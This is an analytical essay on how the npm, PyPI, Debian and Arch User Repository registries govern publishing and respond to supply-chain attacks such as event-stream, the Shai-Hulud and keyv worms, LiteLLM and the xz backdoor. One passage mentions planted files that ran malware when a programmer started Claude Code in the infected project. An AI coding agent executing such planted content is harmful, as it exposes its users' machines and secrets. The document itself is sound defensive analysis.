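Dominic Tarr had written hundreds of npm packages, including event-stream, which had about 1.5 million downloads a week in 2018. He had not used it for years, and Security Affairs quotes him as saying that he got nothing from maintaining it. A stranger called right9ctrl made useful contributions to the project and then offered to take it over, and Tarr agreed.

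The stranger then made event-stream depend on a new package, flatmap-stream, which he had created for the attack. Its source code on GitHub looked harmless, but the copy on npm contained extra, encrypted code. This code ran only in software related to Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet, where it tried to steal users' private keys. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* points out that npm did not require a published package to match its public source.

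The malware went unnoticed for more than two months. In late October, a programmer wondered why an unrelated tool was showing a warning about an outdated encryption function. Three weeks later, a student named Ayrton Sparling traced the warning to the attack. npm's security team removed the malicious code on 26 November and took control of event-stream, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*.

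Nobody broke a rule when event-stream changed hands. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr, writing as dominictarr (2018), explained that he had written the code for fun and warned that many other packages had become a burden to their authors. More than 1,500 packages relied on event-stream, but Tarr maintained it alone and no longer needed it. The attacker exploited this shortage of labour, which Yin and colleagues call "collective inaction", by offering to help.

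npm's rules on ownership still don't deal with this directly. npm's *Dispute Resolution* lets staff refuse even a valid claim to a name if the transfer would put users at risk, and it doesn't accept inactivity as grounds for a claim. But those rules cover disputes, and event-stream changed hands by agreement.

### Shai-Hulud and Axios

An attacker can steal a maintainer's account instead of winning her trust. On 8 September 2025, attackers tampered with 18 packages with a combined total of more than 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025). Six days later, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself).

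The attackers first used stolen accounts to add a script to popular packages. As soon as someone installed one of them, the script searched the computer for tokens, which are secret strings that let a program log in or publish without a password. With a stolen npm token, the worm could publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, and the people who installed those became the next victims. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

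A second wave followed within months. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) reports that the new version stole more kinds of secrets, could destroy data, and behaved differently on the servers that companies use to build software. The malware also raised the version numbers of infected packages to make them look like ordinary updates. Attackers could keep some of the stolen tokens for weeks or months before using them, so removing the infected packages didn't end the danger.

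In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of Axios, a popular package for sending web requests.

Stolen accounts are the source of few malicious npm packages but nearly all downloads of them. Researchers at the software company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports that hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure. Downloads are a rough measure of harm, since automated systems often download the same package many times. Even so, the gap is so large that barriers to new publishers could have prevented only a small part of the exposure.

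### Shorter tokens, stronger logins and trusted publishing

After the first wave, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposed allowing only three ways to publish. A maintainer could publish from her own computer with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Alternatively, she could use either a token that expired after seven days or trusted publishing, which needs no stored token.

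GitHub also planned to replace the six-digit codes that many maintainers used as their second factor. A fake login page can trick someone into typing such a code. The replacement, FIDO, relies on a device that responds only to the genuine website.

To use trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which code repository and release script may publish her package. When the script runs, the build system gives it a short-lived credential that identifies the repository and script, and npm accepts the release if these match her settings. A worm that searches the build server finds no long-lived npm token to steal. npm also attaches a provenance record of the source code version the build system used. That makes it harder to hide extra code in the published copy, as the event-stream attacker did.

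PyPI, the Python registry, introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. GitHub had meant to let maintainers adopt it at their own pace, but after Shai-Hulud it urged them to switch as soon as possible.

Switching to trusted publishing was harder for some maintainers than for others. At first, it worked only with build systems from GitHub and GitLab, and npm added CircleCI in April 2026. Each package could have only one configuration, so maintainers who used separate scripts for test versions and final releases had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token. GitHub removed that limit in September 2026 after feedback from maintainers (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

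OffSeq's *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* notes that the token reform still lets maintainers create 90-day tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. In July 2026, npm (2026) barred publishers of security tools from using such tokens to release directly, which suggests that other publishers still can.

### A worm that used trusted publishing

In the Axios attack, the clearest warning sign was that the malicious versions had no provenance record. In May 2026, an attacker got around this by hijacking the build system of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages, and publishing 84 malicious versions in six minutes, all with valid provenance.

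A larger attack followed on 4 August. The timeline in *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, begins with keyv, a data-storage package with about 154 million downloads a week.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Using the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer, the attacker adds malware to the source code. |
| 09:35 | The project's own release script publishes the infected version through trusted publishing. |
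| 09:38 | The worm starts to publish infected versions of other people's packages. |
| 10:17 | Someone raises the first public alarm on GitHub. |
| 10:39 | npm starts to remove infected versions. |
| About 11:15 | keyv's default version returns to a safe one. |
| 13:20 | The count reaches 444 packages and 2,212 versions. |

At its usual rate, keyv would have had about 1.5 million downloads in the 100 minutes before npm reversed the release, though many would have been of older versions. Estimates of the worm's total spread differ. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted just over 1,300 infected versions two days later.

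The attacker also planted files in keyv's source code that ran the malware when a programmer opened the project in a popular editor or started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside it. Programmers could be infected this way without installing anything from npm.

The provenance record for keyv accurately showed which source code the build system had used, but it couldn't show whether the maintainer had approved that code. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) had announced a possible remedy in May. With staged publishing, which is optional, a new release waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. This might have stopped the first infected releases, unless the attacker also had the maintainer's second factor.

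Other changes apply by default. GitHub (2026) now makes high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react. Version 12 of npm's client blocks installation scripts unless the user approves them. Both Shai-Hulud and the August worm relied on such scripts, although malware can also run later, when a program uses the infected package.

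### Scanning and false alarms

Since July 2026, npm has scanned each release before anyone can install it. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes. npm then publishes the release, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. A publisher may be able to appeal a block.

A few months earlier, GitHub had explained why a person checked every detection before staff acted. Hundreds of new packages a day were malicious, but even a 1% error rate would disrupt hundreds of honest releases. For example, if 300 of 30,000 daily releases are malicious, a scanner that catches all of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 297 false alarms. About half of the releases it flags would be honest.

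OpenSourceMalware, a critic of the new system, argues that nobody could review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes each, so npm must have automated a decision it had called too risky to automate. It also cites as evidence a new rule requiring publishers of legitimate security tools to declare any features that resemble malware. GitHub does hold some releases for manual review but hasn't given figures for false alarms or successful appeals.

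The scans also miss some malware. The infected version of keyv appeared a week after GitHub announced the scans, so either the scanner failed to catch it or the system didn't yet cover every release. Obscure malware can last much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages published since August 2023. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) adds that public security warnings didn't cover all of them.

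### Waiting periods and who installs first

Users can also protect themselves by waiting until a release has been public for a few days before installing it. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, has waited three days by default, except for security fixes. The software developer Andrew Nesbitt surveyed similar settings in package managers in March 2026 and was tracking several new ones by September.

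A three-day wait would have protected a project from the infected version of keyv, but not from the malicious code in event-stream, which went undetected for more than two months. An attacker who knows that users wait three days can also write malware that stays inactive for longer.

Waiting also raises a free-rider problem. A user who waits while others install a release is safer, but only because they take the risk for him. If everyone waits, nobody may discover malware in the release until the wait is over. Suppose that only users can discover it, and that each installation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to discovery. Finding the malware will then take 10,000 installations on average, whether everyone installs at once or waits three days, so the delay only postpones the harm.

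The result changes if people can find malware without becoming victims. Suppose scanners and researchers catch 90% of malicious releases within three days. If everyone waits, only the remaining 10% reach users, and the average falls to 1,000 infected installations per malicious release. In August, StepSecurity flagged infected versions within minutes of publication and ran the malware in an isolated environment to study it. Event-stream is closer to the first case, since its discovery began with a warning on a user's screen. A waiting period therefore involves less free riding when more inspection happens without users.

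Little evidence yet shows that these reforms have reduced attacks. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* (2026) recorded 14 attack campaigns across several registries in 2025 and 37 in the first half of 2026. Attacks might have risen faster without the reforms, and some of the increase may reflect better detection. Several of npm's most important changes also came in or after May 2026, too late to affect these figures much.

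### Who makes npm's rules

Judged by Ostrom's design principles, npm does better at policing than at sharing power.

| Design principle | Does npm satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Partly. Each name has a clear owner, but anyone may publish, and an owner may hand a package to a stranger. |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to costs | Poorly. Companies can use packages for free while maintainers such as Tarr get nothing for their work. |
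| 3. Collective choice | Poorly. GitHub asks for comments but makes the decisions. |
| 4. Monitoring | Largely. Scanners and outside researchers check releases, but they don't answer to users. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Largely. Staff can hold or block a release without banning the publisher. |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Partly. Opening a support ticket is easy, but the company is the judge. |
| 7. Right to organise | Poorly. Publishers and users have no rule-making powers that the company must respect. |
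| 8. Nested enterprises | Partly. Organisations can run private registries and users can set waiting periods, but neither has a role in governing npm. |

npm has been fairly open about its rules. The company kept its policies in a public repository where anyone could follow the changes, and in 2016 it invited comments on the new limits on withdrawal. But a comment isn't a vote. GitHub generally announces npm's new rules itself, whereas PyPI, like the Rust registry, puts policy changes through public debate first, as Nesbitt notes.

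Central control lets npm act quickly. It changed the withdrawal rules within about a week of left-pad, and getting millions of programmers to agree would probably have taken much longer. The disadvantage is that the people who know most about publishing often find problems with a rule only after it takes effect, as happened with the limit of one trusted-publishing configuration per package.

npm also still depends on maintainers' willing cooperation, which imposed rules and penalties can weaken, as DeCaro and colleagues found. A thief with a stolen account won't care whether npm's rules are democratic, but an honest maintainer decides whether to turn on staged publishing, and she may not bother if she sees it as one more chore that GitHub has given her.

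## PyPI: quarantine, name rules and volunteer reporters

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, is about as open to new publishers as npm, but it belongs to a nonprofit, the Python Software Foundation, rather than a company. PyPI opened in 2003, and volunteers kept it running for most of its history. In 2023 the foundation hired Mike Fiedler to work full-time on its safety and security. In May 2026 he was still the only full-time safety employee, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, and a handful of volunteer administrators shared the work. The registry holds more than 700,000 projects (PyPI's word for a package with all its versions). Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts over 900 new projects a day.

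### How PyPI makes its rules

Major changes to Python and its packaging tools usually start as a Python Enhancement Proposal, or PEP, a numbered public document that describes a change and the reasons for it. PyPI's rules on names began as PEP 541, which the programmer Łukasz Langa posted in draft to a public mailing list in January 2017. Coghlan (2017), in *RFC*, replied that if PyPI couldn't reach a project's owner privately, it should also try the project's public issue tracker, so that the project's users could respond. Later the same day, Langa (2017), in *RFC 2*, posted a second version that covered trademarks and the foundation's legal role. In March 2018, the foundation's packaging working group voted to accept the proposal.

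Smaller changes go through public discussion without a PEP. Until July 2026, for example, a publisher could add files to a release long after it came out, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added malware to an old version that users trusted. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the rule change. Programmers first discussed the change in January 2024, but some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python, and the discussion stalled. It resumed in March 2026, after attackers compromised two popular packages.

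A post in the forum thread *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* showed that since the start of 2025, 1,295 projects had added a file to a release at least 14 days after publishing it, or two or three a day. In a narrower search, only 56 of the top 15,000 packages had done so to support the latest Python version. People at a packaging meeting roughly agreed that such projects could issue a new release instead, and Seth Larson, who works on security for the foundation, went ahead with the restriction.

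Most participants follow a technical forum or attend conferences, and they had no formal vote. Still, publishers could object before the rule took effect, whereas npm's maintainers ran into the limit of one trusted-publishing configuration after it was already in effect. The disadvantage was that the gap stayed open for two and a half years after the first discussion, although PyPI knows of no attack that used it.

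### Who gets an abandoned name

Under PEP 541, a project counts as abandoned only if its owner is unreachable, it has had no release for twelve months, and the owner has shown no activity on its home page, if it has one. PyPI's administrators try to contact the owner at least three times and give up after six weeks.

PyPI's *Name Retention* sets out what a claimant must prove. Someone who wants to continue the project has to show that they tried and failed to contact the owner, that they have already made improvements in a separate copy, and why publishing that copy under another name wouldn't be acceptable. The test is stricter for someone who wants the name for a different project, which must already exist and be notable, and download figures must indicate that nobody uses the old one. In both cases the administrators can still refuse if they have other reservations.

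In *PEP 541*, van Rossum (2018) recalled that the type checker mypy regained its name because the old project holding it was inactive and the owner didn't answer email. After a transfer, the old files stay on PyPI unless the new owner deletes them, according to a reply in *The fate of artifacts after a PEP 541 transfer?*. Software that needs an old version can therefore keep working as long as the new owner keeps that version's files.

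PyPI does not settle disputes over active projects. If two developers fall out and both want to keep the name, or a well-known project finds that someone else has taken its name, the administrators tell them to work it out themselves. This keeps the administrators' work manageable, because checking dates and emails takes much less judgement than deciding who deserves a name.

Under these rules, Kik would probably have failed to get its name from Azer Koçulu, because he was reachable and did not want to give it up. Its best hope would have been a trademark claim, since the foundation can transfer a name at its discretion to deal with infringement. Owners are also less protected than they first appear, because the packaging working group can reassign a name even when a claim does not meet every requirement.

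The rules are also weak against a patient attacker. The stranger who took over event-stream had made useful contributions. Someone like him could meet the tests for continuing an abandoned project, and then only the administrators' reservations could stop him.

Making a claim costs very little because it requires no lawyer or hearing. The claimant opens an issue in PyPI's public support tracker and explains how the case meets each criterion. Valencia's water court is also cheap to use, but its members decide on the spot.

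PyPI used to take a very long time to process transfer requests. They were already piling up in late 2017, while PEP 541 awaited acceptance, according to a message quoted in *Outstanding questions for PEP 541* (Stufft, 2017). Acceptance was delayed partly because people couldn't agree how many downloads showed that a project was in use. Accepting the proposal did not provide anyone to process the requests. When Maria became PyPI's first support specialist in July 2024, the queue was a year and four months behind and the support procedures were undocumented (Maria, 2026, *Dispatch from PyPI Land*). PyPI (2025) gives the earlier backlog as nine months.

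PyPI handled more than 500 name requests in 2025 and had cleared the backlog by December. New requests now get a first response within about a week. The criteria were already in place, so the main thing missing had been staff time.

### From deletion to quarantine

Anyone with a PyPI account can report a malicious project by giving the project's address, explaining the danger and linking to the suspicious code. Before March 2024, reporters sent reports by email, and administrators sorted them by hand. PyPI (2023) acknowledged that this process could not scale easily or cope with duplicate reports.

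An administrator then reviews the report. Until August 2024, the main remedy was to delete the project, often with a ban on reusing its name. Deletion was very hard to undo, so a mistake could badly hurt an honest publisher. But users could keep installing malware until the review was finished. In May 2023, malicious uploads arrived faster than PyPI's administrators could handle them, partly because several administrators were on leave. PyPI stopped accepting new accounts and projects for about 30 hours, according to Veracode's *PyPI New Account Suspension Pauses Attacks*.

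PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the alternative that Fiedler built. An administrator can hide a suspicious project from the index that installers read, so that users can't easily install it. The owner can't change the project while it is hidden. After reviewing it, an administrator either deletes the project or restores it with its files and history intact. Fiedler designed the controls to work on a phone because administrators often handle reports at night or on holiday.

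The advantage is that an administrator can act with less certainty. Suppose that leaving malware up for a few more hours costs users 100, and that wrongly deleting an honest project costs 900. An administrator who thinks a project is malicious with probability p should delete it only if

100p > 900(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 90%. If wrongly quarantining the project costs only 25, the threshold falls to 20%. The numbers are illustrative, and the cost of a wrongful quarantine would be much higher for a package that thousands of companies install every hour.

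PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and released only one. Its publisher had disguised the code, which PyPI forbids, and fixed the problem after administrators contacted them. With so few releases, it seems administrators were still quarantining projects only when they were almost sure the projects were malicious. They also contacted more than 20 other owners about similar violations and explained how to correct them, much like the small first penalty Ostrom found in irrigation communities.

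Quarantine is one of several project status markers, which PEP 792 standardises so that installers and copies of the registry can read them. An ordinary project is "active". Owners can mark a project they no longer maintain as "archived", which warns users without removing its files. Dominic Tarr could have used something like this for event-stream instead of handing it to a stranger, though an archived package still needs someone to fix its bugs.

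PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. In 2023, most responses took less than about eight hours, according to PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023). These times are counted from when someone reports a project, so they exclude the hours or days before anyone noticed it.

PyPI appears to have had less malware in 2025 than in 2024. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs detected 891 cases, down from 1,575. As with npm, though, the number of cases is a poor measure of the risk to users.

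### Why administrators turned down automated detectors

PyPI tried scanning uploads itself in 2020, but two years later its administrators were ignoring the results. To find out why, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher. They also tested PyPI's own checks and two other tools, Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor and Bandit4Mal, on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. They assumed that the popular and random packages were benign.

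All three tools look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Vu and colleagues first scanned only setup.py, which can run during installation and often contains the malware, and then scanned every Python file. The table shows the share of packages that set off at least one alert.

| Tool | Malicious, setup.py only | Random, setup.py only | Malicious, all files | Popular, all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
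| PyPI's checks | 58.9% | 14.9% | 85.7% | 94.2% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | 50.6% | 33.1% | 85.1% | 96.6% |
| Bandit4Mal | 66.7% | 70.2% | 90.5% | 96.6% |

When the tools scanned every file, they flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Popular packages contain far more code, and legitimate programs also connect to the internet and run commands. Requiring more alerts before flagging a package didn't solve the problem, because the tools then missed most of the malware.

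The administrators wanted a false positive rate of at most 0.001%, and even lower for a scanner that blocked uploads. PyPI had about 20,000 releases a week, and an administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At a minute per alert, a 15% false positive rate would have meant 3,000 false alarms and 50 hours of work a week. A rate of 0.1% would have used up the 20 minutes. At 0.001%, a false alarm would have come about once every five weeks.

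PyPI's administrators did not mind missing some malware. Many malicious packages had almost no real downloads, and the administrators believed that a skilled attacker could get past any scanner. They thought their other security work would help users more.

Three interviews are a small sample, although fewer than ten people worked on malware scanning at PyPI at the time. The tools are also old now, and npm has scanned every release before publication since July 2026. PyPI automatically checks for new names that imitate existing ones, but in mid-2026 uploads still became available immediately, and outsiders scanned the code afterwards.

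Those outsiders now have more power than they did in 2022. In his 2024 post, Fiedler suggested automatically quarantining a project when two established researchers reported it, or one researcher and one ordinary user. PyPI has since built an automatic system that gives extra weight to trusted reporters. These reporters filter out their own scanners' false alarms before sending reports, so an administrator sees only cases that a person or a well-tested tool has already checked.

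### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build system, and obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. They uploaded versions containing malware that stole passwords and other credentials.

PyPI's incident report (2026) gives these times:

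| Stage | LiteLLM | Telnyx, a second package in the same campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual 1,700. The rate was lower because roughly half of installations were pinned to a specific version, while the rest used the newest.

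Thirteen users reported the package, and PyPI credits the reporting button with speeding up the review. But the first report came 79 minutes after the malware went up. At a steady download rate, the package would have had about 62,000 downloads by then, half the actual total, so a faster response from administrators could have prevented at most half of the downloads.

PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically, but the quarantine took longer than LiteLLM's. The system may have required more than one credible report. An operator who lowers that requirement will stop malware sooner, but will also make it easier for a mistaken or malicious reporter to get a legitimate package quarantined.

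Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* notes that the quarantine blocked every version of LiteLLM, including the safe ones. In 2024, Fiedler considered quarantining single releases but put it off because attacks on established projects were rare. Such attacks have since become one of PyPI's main problems, and blocking a whole project is most disruptive when many people depend on it.

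Both projects switched to trusted publishing after the attack, though attackers later published malware through it at TanStack and keyv.

### Relying on outside reporters

PyPI doesn't pay its outside reporters. Some work for security companies that scan packages for their customers and publicise what they find. Others are volunteers or academics testing their methods. In Talk Python's *Security of everything at PyCon 2026*, Fiedler singles out Kamil Mankowski, a volunteer in Austria whose tools often find malware within 30 minutes of publication with no false positives.

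Castellón's canal guards kept part of the fines they brought in. A security company that reports malware to PyPI gets publicity instead, and a reporter with a good record gains influence over what PyPI quarantines. PyPI could pay for each discovery, but administrators told Vu and colleagues that dishonest researchers might then plant malware so they could report it.

The arrangement has worked well for PyPI, which gets expert monitoring without paying for scanners or sorting through thousands of false alarms. But it has no contract with these companies and can't make them continue. One of them, Phylum, tracked the attacks that led PyPI to close registrations in 2023. Veracode bought Phylum in January 2025. There is no sign that the sale harmed PyPI, but a new owner can decide that scanning a free registry isn't worth the expense.

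Losing a few reporters could greatly increase the share of malicious uploads that reporters miss. Suppose five reporters each catch 60% of malicious uploads within a day, independently of one another. Together they miss 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If three stop, the other two miss 0.4², or 16%. Real reporters probably use similar methods and overlook some of the same malware, so five would miss more than 1%, but losing three would make less difference. Ordinary users would still send reports, though often only after installing the malware.

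Hiring more staff would make PyPI less dependent on outsiders, but Fiedler warns that volunteers may step back when someone is paid to do the work. Larson says he deliberately leaves some tasks for them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* reports that the foundation also plans to build tools that review every upload automatically. Publishers uploaded 3.9 million files in 2025, or about 75,000 a week. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of them and each alarm took a minute to check, the false alarms would take more than 12 hours a week. A paid reviewer could do that work, but not a volunteer with 20 minutes to spare.

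## Debian and the Arch User Repository: reviewed and unreviewed publishing

npm and PyPI let strangers publish and then rely mainly on scanners and outside reporters to catch the bad ones. Debian, a free operating system that volunteers have built on Linux since 1993, admits its publishers one at a time and holds their software back for months or years before most users get it. Arch Linux, another volunteer project, has a reviewed collection of its own. Beside it is the Arch User Repository (AUR), where anyone with an account can publish.

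### How Debian admits developers

Debian has about 1,000 developers. All of them can vote, and most can upload any package. A newcomer usually starts by preparing a package and finding a developer to check and upload it. Later they can become a Debian Maintainer, who may upload particular packages without help. According to Debian's *Applicant's Checklist*, people have usually been Maintainers for six months before they apply to become developers.

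Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* requires each applicant to have an advocate, a developer who has worked with them in recent months and believes they can contribute successfully. The applicant also needs a digital key for signing uploads, and an existing developer has to vouch for the key, normally after meeting the applicant and looking at an identity document. If the applicant lives too far from any other developer, Debian can accept a scanned passport or driving licence signed with the key.

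An application manager then questions the applicant about software licences, Debian's principles and its procedures. Debian ends the application of anyone who doesn't agree with the principles. Under Debian's *Checklist for Application Managers*, the manager's final report includes a log of the whole discussion. The elected project leader appoints the account managers, who make the final decision.

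Debian's newcomers face a version of the dues that Friedman and Resnick found hard to avoid, but at Debian the dues take the form of useful work. Because an expelled developer can't quickly replace the account, expulsion is a real penalty.

### From upload to stable release

Every package new to Debian waits in a queue called NEW until a small team of volunteers has reviewed it. They mainly check its licence, name and packaging, and they don't search all of its code for malware. The wait can last a few hours or several months. Updates to existing packages normally skip the queue, so most of the code that enters Debian never passes through it.

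An accepted package goes into a branch called unstable, which developers and adventurous users run. A program moves it to the testing branch after two, five or ten days, depending on the urgency the developer assigns to the update. The package must also have built correctly, must not break other packages, and must not have serious bugs that the version in testing lacks.

About every two years, Debian freezes the testing branch, fixes the remaining serious bugs and releases the result as stable, the branch that most servers use. Debian 13 came out in August 2025 with 69,830 packages, more than 14,100 of them new. After a release, stable receives little except fixes for security problems and serious bugs.

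### How developers overrule officials

Debian's developers elect a project leader every year, and the leader delegates powers to officials such as the account managers. The developers can overturn a decision by the leader or an official in a general vote, in which they rank the options. A proposal needs five developers to sponsor it. If ten sponsor it, they can suspend the decision immediately, and a quick ballot then settles whether the suspension lasts until the full vote. In a project of 1,000 people, an option needs only about 47 supporters to meet the quorum.

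The developers have used these powers against the account managers, who control membership. In 2008 the managers announced a plan for new classes of member, and the developers voted in a general vote to send it back for further discussion.

In Debian, technical disputes go to a committee of up to eight developers. It can overrule the person responsible for a package, but only by a three-to-one majority. The developers as a whole can overrule the committee by two to one. A member expelled by the account managers can appeal to a committee of people who help admit new members. Publishers on npm and PyPI have no comparable powers.

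### A repository that users have to read

The AUR stores about 100,000 build recipes, which are short scripts that download, build and install a program. Users go there for proprietary programs, test versions and older releases that Arch's official collection lacks. ArchWiki's *AUR submission guidelines* warn that the recipes are unofficial, not thoroughly vetted and used at the user's own risk. Arch tells users to read each recipe before installing it and to read the changes before every update.

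Staff called Package Maintainers operate the AUR. According to ArchWiki's *Package Maintainer guidelines*, they keep it in order, elect their own successors from among active community members, and have the final say in its direction. The thousands of people who publish there have no vote.

The AUR's rules on abandoned packages are much looser than PyPI's. A 2024 version of the ArchWiki guidelines lets staff declare a package orphaned if its owner hasn't updated it or commented within 14 days of a request. PyPI waits at least a year. Until the summer of 2026, anyone with an AUR account could then adopt the orphaned package and change its recipe. People who had installed the package years earlier would receive the new owner's changes as an ordinary update. An AUR attacker didn't have to persuade anyone, whereas the attacker who took over event-stream first had to win over its author.

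The risk of letting any user adopt an orphaned package was well known. *Malware found in the Arch Linux AUR repository* (corbet, 2018) reported that a user called xeactor had adopted an orphaned PDF reader and added a command that downloaded malware. The AUR continued to allow open adoption for another eight years.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The table shows the main incidents since July 2025.

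| Date | What the attackers did | Packages affected | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Uploaded fake "fixed" web browsers | 3 | Up to 46 hours after upload |
| 11 June 2026 onwards | Adopted orphans and added password-stealing malware | About 1,500 | About 30 minutes for one package, longer for others |
| Mid-June 2026 | Inserted spam and profanity into users' settings files | More than 70 | No figure published |
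| 29 July 2026 onwards | Adopted orphans again, with new malware | At least 27 | No figure published |
| October 2026 | Uploaded packages with names like those of popular tools | Hundreds, by the first report | Less than an hour after the report |

The 2025 packages installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. According to Arch Linux's security notice, the attacker uploaded the first package at about 8 p.m. on 16 July, and the packages were deleted by about 6 p.m. on 18 July.

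The June attack was automated. *multiple malicious AUR updates* (darthvader, 2026), a post on the Arch forum, reported that new accounts with random names had taken over several packages its author used to help with. Each package's recipe now fetched a malicious package from npm. When npm took that package down, the attacker switched to another. Arch's staff removed the malware by rewriting the recipes' histories, but this left users unable to check whether they had installed an infected version. PyPI's quarantine avoids this problem by preserving a project's history during review.

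Arch Linux's *Active AUR malicious packages incident* warned of disruption to new accounts, updates and adoptions, and urged users to keep reading the recipes. iTnews' *Arch Linux halts package adoptions after malware hijacking wave* counts more than 1,500 affected packages in June, while *Third wave of attacks on the AUR* reports that Arch removed more than 1,900. According to FOSS Force (2026), infected packages kept appearing after staff thought they had finished the cleanup.

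Arch suspended new registrations, then reopened them on 13 July with small changes. According to Fikar's *AUR opět s malware, zákaz adopce balíčků*, these did not prevent the next wave. About two weeks later, new accounts were adopting packages and adding malware again. Arch disabled adoption on 30 July, and Hexnode (2026) dates the suspension of all uploads to 1 August. Only staff could still make changes. In the forum thread *Persistent AUR SSH maintenance error* (ViGA-FR, 2026), a contributor reported being able to upload again on 11 August. For about ten days, honest publishers couldn't fix their own packages, a delay that open publishing is supposed to avoid.

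### Whether to review everything, adoptions or nothing

After the June attack, The Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers’ secrets* (2026) reported that roughly 13,000 orphaned packages remained in the AUR. Many proposals therefore focused on adoption. In the mailing-list thread *Proposal* (2026), contributors discussed human approval for adoptions and a minimum account age, such as a week, though a patient attacker could wait that long. *[Proposal] Securing orphaned AUR packages and maintainer voting* suggested locking every orphaned package and letting only maintainers with a proven reputation adopt it.

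seth (2026), in *How (and not) to fix the AUR*, objected that adoption was only one way in, since an attacker could also upload a new package under a deceptive name. He also argued that making trusted staff vet all 100,000 packages would turn the AUR into something else, and that they might as well write the recipes themselves. He wanted the AUR to insert a function into recipes at random that stops the installation with a warning. Anyone who reads the recipe can delete it in seconds, while people who install blindly get a fright.

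Rough arithmetic supports him on full review. If half of the 100,000 recipes changed in a month and each change took three minutes to read, the work would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full-time. Checking adoptions would take much less time, about 83 hours if people adopted 500 packages a month and each check took ten minutes. Another user in the thread, cryptearth, pointed out that the cleanup had taken far more work than checking takeover requests would have.

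seth was right that attackers could do without adoption. In October 2026 an account uploaded packages with names such as "yyay", a likely misspelling of yay, a program that many people use to install AUR packages. Markovic (2026), in *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware*, describes how the attacker left the usual installation functions empty and put the malicious command outside them, where someone skimming the file might miss it. A maintainer banned the account and deleted its packages less than an hour after a user raised the alarm.

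The same trick weakens seth's remedy, because a user who opens the file to delete a warning may still miss the malware. Reading separately is also inefficient. If 10,000 users each spend three minutes on the same update, they spend 500 hours on a job that two careful reviewers could do in a combined six minutes. Most users know this and skip the reading, hoping somebody else has looked.

### What Debian's review did against the xz backdoor

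The xz attack shows how well Debian's slower system protects against someone willing to work for trust. xz is a small file-compression tool included in nearly every Linux system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following spring, accounts with almost no other online presence complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that his health limited what he could do. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish releases.

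On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released xz 5.6.0 with a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Jia Tan hid part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the published release but not in the public source code. The event-stream attacker had also published malicious code that was missing from the public source.

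Debian's membership process didn't stop the attack. Jia Tan worked on xz but never needed to join Debian, because Debian's developers package other people's software. One of them uploaded the new version in good faith, and it skipped the NEW queue because it was an update. The backdoor reached the program that handles remote logins only because Debian and some other systems had modified that program in a way that loaded xz's code. The membership requirement did force the attacker to make requests in public. In March, an account called Hans Jansen filed a request for Debian to adopt the next version, 5.6.1, which also contained the backdoor.

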